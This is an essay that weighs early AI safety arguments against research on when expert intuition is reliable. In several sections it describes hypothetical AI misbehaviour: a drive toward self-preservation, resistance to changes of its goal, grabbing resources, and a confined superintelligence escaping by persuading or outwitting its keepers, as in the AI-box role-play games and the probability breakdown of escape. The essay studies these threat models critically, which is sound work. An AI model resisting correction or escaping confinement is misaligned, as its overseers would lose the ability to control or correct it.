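# How Far Expert Intuition Could Be Trusted in Early AI Safety Arguments

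## What did early AI safety researchers claim, and what did they base it on?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that behave as people want. Burden et al. (2023), in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it acts according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats alignment as the technical core of AI safety, a broader effort to prevent harm from AI that also includes company procedures and government standards.

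Many of the worries that still shape AI safety research are older than the systems they concern. From the late 1990s to about 2017, a small number of writers argued that a machine much more intelligent than its makers would be dangerous unless they designed it with great care. These writers had nothing close to such a machine to examine. Parts of their case were nearly proofs, but other parts rested on their intuition about how such a machine would behave. Engineers have since built systems capable enough to test some of these claims, so we can now ask how good that intuition was.

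### A field without a paradigm

People who work on alignment often call it pre-paradigmatic. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a mature science organises itself around admired pieces of past work, which he called paradigms, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Paradigms give researchers further puzzles to solve and a standard for judging the solutions. An immature science has no paradigms, so rival schools follow different procedures and theories and spend much of their energy disputing fundamentals, until one school solves a shared problem impressively enough to win over the others' followers.

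Alignment fits this description fairly well. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from Dovetail, a group doing theoretical research on agents, says the word means that researchers roughly agree on which problems they are trying to understand but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, likewise describes the field as unified by a shared goal rather than a shared methodology. Standards of evidence are unsettled too. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, but the result would be unlikely if these checks were routine.

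Early alignment writing had no accepted procedure for establishing claims, so readers could not check whether a claim had followed one, as they can in a mature science. Readers had to judge the claim by the argument for it and the reputation of the person making it.

### The writers and their texts

The idea of a dangerous machine intelligence had respectable origins. Alan Turing speculated about thinking machines in 1950 and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He saw no harm in conjecture provided that writers made clear "which are proved facts and which are conjectures" (quoted in Burden et al.). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.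 The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993. But the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge, and the more optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, turned the speculation into a programme. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. It later turned to warning about unfriendly AI, and around the start of 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a design for a benevolent machine, but Burden et al. report that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

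The later essays have had more influence. Yudkowsky published them on a blog, and the online forum LessWrong grew out of them. People arguing about the early record often cite two of them, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) and *Magical Categories* (2008). In late 2008 Yudkowsky also debated the economist Robin Hanson at length about how suddenly a powerful AI might arrive. MIRI republished the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

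Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, worked in academia. In 1998 he wrote about when superintelligence might arrive, and in 2002 about human extinction. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) introduced the field's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the arguments to a wide public.

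Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend towards certain behaviours, including self-preservation. By the end of the period, experiments had begun to replace essays. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, recast several of the earlier worries as problems for ordinary machine learning. In 2017, Paul Christiano and several colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which dealt with training actual systems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) counts it among four papers that did most to define technical alignment.

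### Three families of claim

These writers disagreed about many things, including timing and what to do. Three of their claims about AI itself are specific enough to compare with later evidence.

- Goals: people would fail to write down all they cared about, and a capable system would satisfy what they had written at the expense of what they had left out.
- Boxes: people could not safely confine such a system, even if they let it reach the world only through a narrow, watched channel, because it would persuade or outwit its keepers.
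- Concepts: human categories such as happiness, and moral categories above all, would be hard to instil in a machine by showing it examples.

### What they had instead of experiments

Many of the arguments relied on thought experiments. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the reader's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the reader owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes specified outcomes more probable. The device doesn't accept English, so the reader identifies the mother from a photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If the reader rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".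 In a note added in May 2024, he stresses that the essay was about how much information it takes to describe human values, not whether a machine could understand them. This distinction matters a great deal when scoring the claim about concepts.

The same essay relies on an analogy with evolution. Some early biologists expected that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. When researchers imposed that selection on beetles in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Yudkowsky reads this as a warning about search processes in general, because the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves, and natural selection was not limited to those. An analogy like this shows that the mistake is possible, but not how often designers of AI will make it.

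Decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, made the arguments more rigorous. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference presentation from March 2008, starts with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will pay for each leg and end up back at the start, having spent money for no gain. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must behave as if it assigned a number (a utility) to every outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and picked the action with the highest total.

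Omohundro forecast that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" would converge on such behaviour, because a machine able to rewrite itself would search for its own irrationalities and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. The theorem does not show how many resources this would take, or whether a real machine would search for its irrationalities at all. Burden et al. point out that human beings, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise any utility function.

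*Magical Categories* uses a counting argument against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to have what they learned built in as their motive. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is any way of sorting all those images into "yes" and "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any set of labelled photographs that people could ever collect will therefore fit a vast number of concepts besides the one they had in mind. Which of these a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others.

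The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it gives no information about the inductive bias of any particular machine. For that, Yudkowsky relied on a story about an army neural network that was meant to spot tanks but supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He said the story might not be true.

The closest thing to an experiment was a role-playing game. In 2002, Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, using only conversation. A third game followed in 2005. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that the gatekeeper released the AI in all three games.

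MIRI's own researchers saw that this kind of support was weak. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalize them mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent resources to use in each. The agent may care about some regions and be indifferent to others. Extra resources can widen its choices but never narrow them. If the agent can take resources from a region it does not care about without a lasting loss of resources, taking them never leaves it worse off by its own standards, and it has a motive to take them whenever they would help elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares described their theorems as mathematically easy, and claimed support for the older intuitions only "insofar as these simple models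 apply to reality", which remained a matter of judgement.

### One argument taken apart

Bostrom, for example, uses both derivation and judgement in a few paragraphs explaining why the first goal people give a superintelligence matters so much. Put in order, his reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. A rational agent chooses among its options by how well each serves the goals it has now. (Premise, and close to a definition.)
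2. An agent whose top goal is X would usually make X less likely by turning itself into an agent that wants Y. (Premise.)
3. Such an agent will not choose to turn itself into one that wants Y. (Derived from 1 and 2.)
4. A superintelligence will have a single, explicit top goal, so that step 3 applies to it. (Assumed. Bostrom grants that humans may have no top goal, and says only that a superintelligence "may be structured differently".)
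5. The first superintelligence will be so powerful that nobody can correct it afterwards. (Felt. Bostrom gives reasons, namely its skill at planning and the technologies it could invent, but the verdict arrives with the words "it is plausible to suppose" and "Quite possibly".)
6. The choice of the first goal may therefore decide humanity's future. (Derived, but only if 4 and 5 hold.)

Bostrom uses step 3 here for reassurance, since a machine that starts out friendly would want to stay friendly. But the same step implies that a machine with a harmful goal would want to keep it, and elsewhere in the paper the paperclip maker resists every attempt to change its goal.

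Step 5 is an example of expert intuition, a judgement that someone with long experience reaches without being able to derive it fully from stated premises. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that the reliability of such judgements depends on a regular environment and prompt feedback. People studying superintelligence had neither. Bostrom did separate argument from intuition, calling the point in step 3 "elementary" and hedging step 5. Other passages in this literature don't show where the argument ends and the intuition begins. *Magical Categories* moves from the counting argument to an unhedged forecast that a superintelligence built to value smiles "would rip off your face" and mass-produce it.

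### Why some of the claims can now be tested

Two techniques, reinforcement learning and language models, have changed the situation. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training repeatedly adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next word in a text. To predict well, it has to learn a lot about grammar, facts and how people talk about things. Developers can then train it further for a particular task or describe the task to it in words.

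The 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues matters because it let people supply the reward without writing a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Two of the other papers that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* treats as canonical apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, one to make them follow instructions and the other to make them helpful and harmless.

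Researchers can use such systems to observe behavior relevant to each family of claim. A reward is a stated goal, so they can compare what a system did to earn it with what its designers intended. A language model was trained on text that uses words like "harm" and "happiness" in millions of contexts, so they can give it borderline cases and see whether it sorts them as people do. They can also confine a model that operates software to a closed environment and see whether it gets out.

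How much such observations bear on the early claims depends on what kind of system each claim was about. Omohundro said he did not care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, so today's neural networks are fair evidence if they count as "sufficiently powerful". Bostrom was writing about an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Navaie argues that nobody can ethically run a test that ends in failure on a machine like that, and that a pass would prove little if the machine could tell it was being tested.

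## When does experience produce intuition that can be trusted?

When nobody can test a claim decisively, readers have to decide how far to trust the person making it. Psychologists have studied this problem in professions where judgments can eventually be checked, and for decades they were divided. Gary Klein belonged to a camp that admired experts' intuition, and Daniel Kahneman to one that kept finding that simple formulas could beat it. After comparing their views for several years, Kahneman and Klein reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed about most of what mattered.

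### Firefighters and nurses

Researchers who admired expert intuition started from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had masters think aloud while they chose a move, and found that they came up with a few very good moves almost at once, while novices considered more moves with less direction. William Chase and Herbert Simon then had players look briefly at a board and recall it. According to Larrick and Feiler's (2015) review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, masters remembered more than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters had learned to recognise patterns, perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 of them, and Simon later called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

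For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had served 23 years on average, about difficult incidents they had handled. The commanders reported comparing options at only 16 of 156 decision points, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two options under time pressure and compare those. In over 80% of cases, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type, and recognising it brought the usual response to mind.

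Klein and his colleagues turned this into the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps.

1. The commander takes in cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy feel in the roof, and matches the scene to a familiar type of fire.
2. The match brings expectations about what will happen next and a queue of possible responses, with the most typical one first.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first response in this particular place.
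4. If the response works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander moves on to the next one in the queue.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was dangling from the metal supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The commander took less than a minute to think through how to rescue her. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front and she was face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and rejected the idea because it would endanger everyone. A second standard strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind.

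The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised a plain rope would have been better. So even a very experienced commander using this method quickly gets a workable answer, but not necessarily the best one. The study also relied on commanders' memories, and it set out to learn how they decided, not how often they were right.

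The research on nurses is closer to a test of accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. By going through specific cases with them, the researchers identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues went into a training programme. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes a similar problem in detecting a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it. Its early signs may mean little individually but suggest trouble when they occur together.

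The nurses' case is probably the best precedent for taking an unexplained judgement seriously. An expert may know something without being able to say how, and a patient interviewer may be able to recover the reasons. But the nurses had seen many sick babies, and a blood test eventually showed whether they had been right about each one.

### Clinicians and formulas

The sceptical camp goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl attributed this partly to systematic errors, such as judging each case on its details and forgetting how common the outcome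 was.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported a stranger result. He asked 29 clinicians to say whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. The profiles came from 861 patients whose diagnoses others had established independently. For each clinician, Goldberg then fitted a formula of the form

judgement = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

where the x's are a patient's scores and the w's are the weights the clinician appeared to give them. The formula was a crude copy of the clinician and contained no outside knowledge about mental illness. On new cases it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, which is that people are inconsistent. A clinician may read the same profile differently on two occasions, but the formula can't.

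Later work supported Meehl, though experts often did as well as formulas. A 2000 review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein point out that the formulas were often wrong too. Most of these tasks offered only weak clues, and a formula's main advantage was that it used them consistently.

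Kahneman's scepticism came partly from his own experience interviewing candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could predict how they would perform, but statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He still felt the same confidence after learning this, and named it the "illusion of validity".

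### The conditions for skill

If intuition is recognition, then skilled intuition requires two things. First, the environment must have enough validity, meaning that the cues an expert can observe are reliably linked to what happens later. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but there is probably no public sign of where a share price is going, because traders would already have acted on it. Second, the expert needs an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which Kahneman and Klein describe as prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

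An environment can be valid, meaning regular enough to learn from, even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose hands they played well, but good play still improves their chances in a way they can learn. People can also fail to develop skill in a regular environment if they lack the chance to learn it. Firefighters who understand house fires, for example, may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its structural supports is damaged.

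Experts who lack these conditions still have intuitions, which feel the same to them as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of a story fit together, so flimsy but repetitive evidence can make people very sure. As a result, people are poorly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

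The early AI literature is vulnerable to this problem. The Outcome Pump, the paperclip maker and the machine that mass-produces smiles are vivid stories that fit together very well, and they are useful illustrations of one idea, but they do not count as three observations.

Expertise also tends to be patchy, or "fractionated" as Kahneman and Klein call it, and they think this is normal among professionals. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud, and a weather forecaster may predict temperature well but hail less well. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logical structure as one they were good at, but in an unfamiliar setting, and their performance fell sharply. The experts had learned rules of thumb that worked in one setting, and understood the underlying concept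 much less well than their skill suggested.

Whether to trust Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's intuition therefore depends on the task, not just on whether he was an expert. A philosopher can get good feedback on whether an argument is valid, because colleagues will find its flaws. A researcher who examines many proposed designs for a safe AI may learn to spot their flaws quickly. But predicting what an actual machine will do is a different skill from either of these, and both the expert and the audience can easily miss when the expert moves from judging arguments or designs to predicting a machine's behavior.

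### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, called an environment "kind" if people learn the right lessons from it and "wicked" if they learn the wrong ones. Feedback is plentiful and accurate in a kind environment, and poor, missing or misleading in a wicked one. His favourite example was a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his forecasts kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

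Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match, or differ only by chance. It is wicked if they differ systematically, and this can happen in four ways:

- The learning setting leaves out part of the target, as when an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.
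- The learning setting includes cases that no longer occur in the target.
- The two overlap only partly, for instance because the people an employer selected then got special help.
- The two have nothing in common.

Hogarth and his colleagues give prediction beyond the range of past data as one example of the first kind, and this fairly describes early AI safety. Its writers could learn from people, animals, evolution and ordinary software, but they applied the lessons to an intellect far beyond any of these. Omohundro tried to show that the setting they learned from overlaps with the one they made predictions about, because some rules of rational choice would hold for any goal-seeking system. A critic might say that the two settings have almost nothing in common. Hogarth and his colleagues offer little help to either side, since they say it is unclear how people should correct for observations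 they could not make. A larger sample may not help if cases are missing for a systematic reason, so more experience with weak software would not necessarily have improved anyone's intuition about a superintelligence.

### Shanteau's list, and some doubts about the theory

James Shanteau had already argued in *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) that the two camps disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work. Researchers on decision-making had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked at experts in fields like physics, where the object of study is stable. He found good performance among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.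 From these cases he identified ten features of tasks associated with good or bad expert judgement.

One problem with using lists and conditions like these to grade a field is that it is hard to measure validity without looking at how experts perform. Kahneman and Klein admit that nobody knew in advance how Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters would turn out. When the experts did no better than newspaper readers, Kahneman and Klein inferred that the task was impossible. This is close to circular, because any failure by experts could then count as proof of a bad environment. In some cases, like that of share prices, they do have arguments that don't depend on how experts perform, and someone who calls AI forecasting a zero-validity environment needs one too.

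Most situations fall somewhere between high and low validity. Klein told the McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions would fail a test of high validity but were still far above the hopeless cases. Expertise may even help most in this middle range. *The Moderating Effects of Problem Characteristics* argues that experts outperform novices by the most on moderately structured problems and by the least on highly structured or unstructured ones. In an experiment with a moderately structured problem, experts picked out fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices did and made more accurate judgements.

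Shanteau later became wary of broad verdicts, and in *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) he and Len Dalgleish argued for assessing experts on the specific tasks of their field rather than by general characteristics. This counts against either trusting or dismissing "AI safety researchers" as a group.

A defender of the early writers could also say that real experts adapt to new situations. Klein thinks that noticing when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern is a mark of genuine expertise. This may be true, but there is little evidence for it. Ward, Gore and colleagues, in *Adaptive skill as the conditio sine qua non of expertise*, reviewed 140 publications on expertise and adaptation and found much conceptual discussion but few data.

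Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* attributes to Weiss and Shanteau the proposal to look for consistency in such cases, meaning that an expert should treat like cases alike and different cases differently. This is reasonable for a doctor without a definitive test, but consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently from the stars to human behaviour and still have no success at predicting it.

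### Applying the list to a confined superintelligence

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reprinted Shanteau's list and placed AI prediction "strongly in the right column", the one for poor performance. For predictions of when AI would arrive, the only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expect such predictions to contain errors. But "AI prediction" covers very different claims, and Shanteau later advised looking at specific tasks. One such task, for a writer in the 2000s, was judging whether a confined superintelligence would get out.

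| Experts do better with | Experts do worse with | "A confined superintelligence will get out" |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | Worse: the system could adapt to its keepers |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Mostly worse, though hardware and software are things |
| Agreement about the stimuli | Disagreement about the stimuli | Worse: there was no such system to look at |
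| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Disputed |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Worse for "will", better for "could" |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Disputed |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Worse |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mixed |
| Decomposable problems | Problems that can't be decomposed | Better, if the writer does the work |
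| Common decision aids | Rare decision aids | Mixed: aids existed for security, not for superintelligence |

A claim that scores badly here may still be true, but the writer's feeling of certainty adds little to any arguments they can give for it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn non-experts against rejecting expert judgement out of hand, because it may be the best tool available in a subject this hard.

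A defender has the most to say about predictability. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict the result quite well. Similarly, someone might be justified in expecting a superintelligence to escape without being able to say how it would. But skill only helps if the position allows a win. Even the best player can't checkmate anyone with a lone king, and people disagree about whether a well-built box would leave a superintelligence in that position or in something more like a normal game.

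Whether the task is unique depends on what it is compared with. There will be only one first superintelligence, but people have often escaped from prison, hacked through software barriers and conned their way past guards. These cases provide real experience, though they are all contests between humans, so we can learn more from them about the weaknesses of guards than about the abilities of a superintelligence.

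It is harder to argue that Yudkowsky had the feedback needed to develop reliable intuition. His role-playing games gave him quick and clear results, but he could learn from them only how well he could persuade someone who had agreed to play. Because a person played the part of the AI, the games gave him no experience with a real one.

The entry in the row about errors depends on how strong the claim is. A writer who claims only that a confined system could get out can be mistaken about nine escape routes out of ten and still be right. The stronger claim, that it very likely will get out, leaves much less room for mistakes, so the one feature that Armstrong and colleagues counted in favour of timeline predictions doesn't carry over to it.

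They also say that experts can do better by breaking a problem into parts, and this one breaks fairly easily into three. The system has to try to leave, find a way out, and not be stopped in time. Someone who is 90% sure of each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 73% sure of the whole, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. But finding a way out may be easier than it looks, since any one route is enough. If there were three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

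These figures are invented, but the exercise shows who might know what. A security engineer has relevant experience with software flaws, and a psychologist has relevant experience with how people give in to persuasion. Nobody had experience of how much intelligence beyond the human level would change either.

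## What happens to expert judgement in other fields with little feedback?

Political forecasters, philosophers, particle physicists and mathematicians also make judgements that nobody can check for years, if ever. Enough of these judgements have now been checked, or at least tested for consistency, to give some idea of how reliable expert judgement was likely to be in early AI safety.

### Political forecasts

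Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports on more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. In a typical question, the expert divided 100% among three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate staying about the same, rising or falling.

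This format gave Tetlock a simple benchmark, which was to assign a probability of one third to each outcome. On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as that. Simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, were more accurate than the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. The experts were also badly calibrated. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time.

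Some experts were more accurate than others, though fame and credentials didn't help. Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they knew enough to build a story around almost any outcome. This gives some reason to doubt early AI safety arguments, because the field's main writers mostly reasoned from one big idea, a powerful machine that pursues its goal single-mindedly. But Tetlock's result is an average over many people and questions, so a particular hedgehog's idea could still be right.

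Most of those forecasts covered only a few years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders, where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

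So expertise can help with forecasts over 25 years, at least on some questions. Specialists perhaps had more to go on with nuclear programmes than with borders, because a nuclear programme takes many years and needs special materials and facilities. The study also suggests checking how a forecaster does on short-range questions about a subject before trusting their long-range forecasts about it. Early AI safety writers made few short-range forecasts that could be used for this check.

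### Philosophers and trolleys

Early AI safety arguments relied heavily on thought experiments, and philosophers have more practice with them than anyone. If practice makes intuitions about imaginary cases more reliable, it should at least stop irrelevant details from affecting those intuitions.

In a 2012 paper, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral puzzles affects philosophers' judgements less than other people's. They gave the puzzles to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, and the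 order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they may have been fitting their principles to the answers they had just given.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce these effects in philosophers. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also tested framing, using a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. Saving 200 of them is the same outcome as letting 400 die, but people choose differently depending on the wording. Neither the delay nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effects.

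Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, has defended philosophical expertise. He argues that because training improves judgement in other disciplines, critics need to show that philosophical training doesn't improve judgement about thought experiments. Much of a philosopher's skill also lies in finding gaps in arguments over months, while colleagues try to refute them, and questionnaires about thought experiments hardly test that skill. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did slightly better than laypeople.

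No one can check which answers to trolley problems are correct, so these experiments measure only whether judgements are stable. The stories about the Outcome Pump and the paperclip maker differ in that they lead to predictions, which can eventually be checked. But a reader who finds such a story compelling has reason to ask whether a different story, or the same one told differently, would have been just as compelling for the opposite conclusion.

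### The Higgs boson and the particles that never came

Particle physicists have had one of the great successes of long-range prediction and, at the same machine, one of the great disappointments.

In 1964 Peter Higgs and two groups of physicists separately worked out how a field filling all of space could give mass to particles. Higgs pointed out that the field should have its own particle. In July 2012, 48 years later, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced that they had found a particle that fitted the prediction. Each team had a signal of about five standard deviations, which random noise would produce about once in 3.5 million tries.

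By 2012 physicists had much more evidence to rely on than Higgs's idea alone. The theory built around his field had correctly predicted the masses of two other particles, the W and the Z, which physicists found in 1983. Without the Higgs or a replacement for it in the equations, the calculated probability of certain collisions rose above 100% at energies of around a trillion electronvolts. That is impossible, so something new had to appear at energies the collider could explore. The argument didn't show what it would be, and Stephen Hawking bet $100 against the Higgs and lost.

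Many of the same physicists expected the collider to find other new particles as well, and their reason was "naturalness". The Higgs particle's mass m is the result of a sum,

m² = m₀² + δm²

where m₀ is a starting value and δm² is a correction from the particle's interactions with others. The correction grows with the energy up to which the theory holds. In the units that particle physicists use, m² is about 10⁴. If the theory holds all the way up to the energies where gravity becomes important at the quantum level, δm² is around 10³⁶. The starting value must then cancel the correction to about 32 digits. Nothing in the equations forbids this, but it looks like an incredible coincidence. Supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner, would remove most of the correction, provided that the partners weren't too heavy.

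Physicists who had bet that supersymmetry would be found conceded in 2016. By the end of the Large Hadron Collider's second run in 2018, its teams had still found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts.

Physicists had reason to take naturalness seriously. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark, shortly before experimenters found it. A defender can also say that the predicted partner particles exist but are too heavy for the collider to produce, though this means accepting a somewhat larger coincidence. That is part of the problem, because a physicist can always accept a little more coincidence and keep the theory, since there is no fixed limit like the 100% limit on probability.

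### The odds on open conjectures

Mathematicians usually get excellent feedback on proofs but very little on conjectures, which may stay open for a whole career. In October 2026, AI models settled several conjectures in a few weeks, and some experts had already written down what they believed about those conjectures.

The conjectures concern how fast a computer can solve certain problems. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ settings to try. The best-known open question in the field, P versus NP, is in effect whether some algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows only like a fixed power of n. If one does, P = NP, but most experts think none does. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger claim that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs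 time 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. The strong version, SETH, is roughly the claim that with longer conditions no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

In 2018 Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, which gives probabilities for major open statements in the field. He gave P ≠ NP 80%, the Exponential Time Hypothesis 70% and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis 25%. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, objected in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the remaining 20% for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". Fortnow thought that people who doubted the conventional view were cherry-picking past surprises and ignoring the many theorems that had turned out as expected. He added that all the field's major surprises had come before the early 1990s.

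OpenAI then announced an algorithm that refutes both ETH and SETH, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Williams looks good on SETH and less good on ETH, but this is really one event, because SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refuted SETH.

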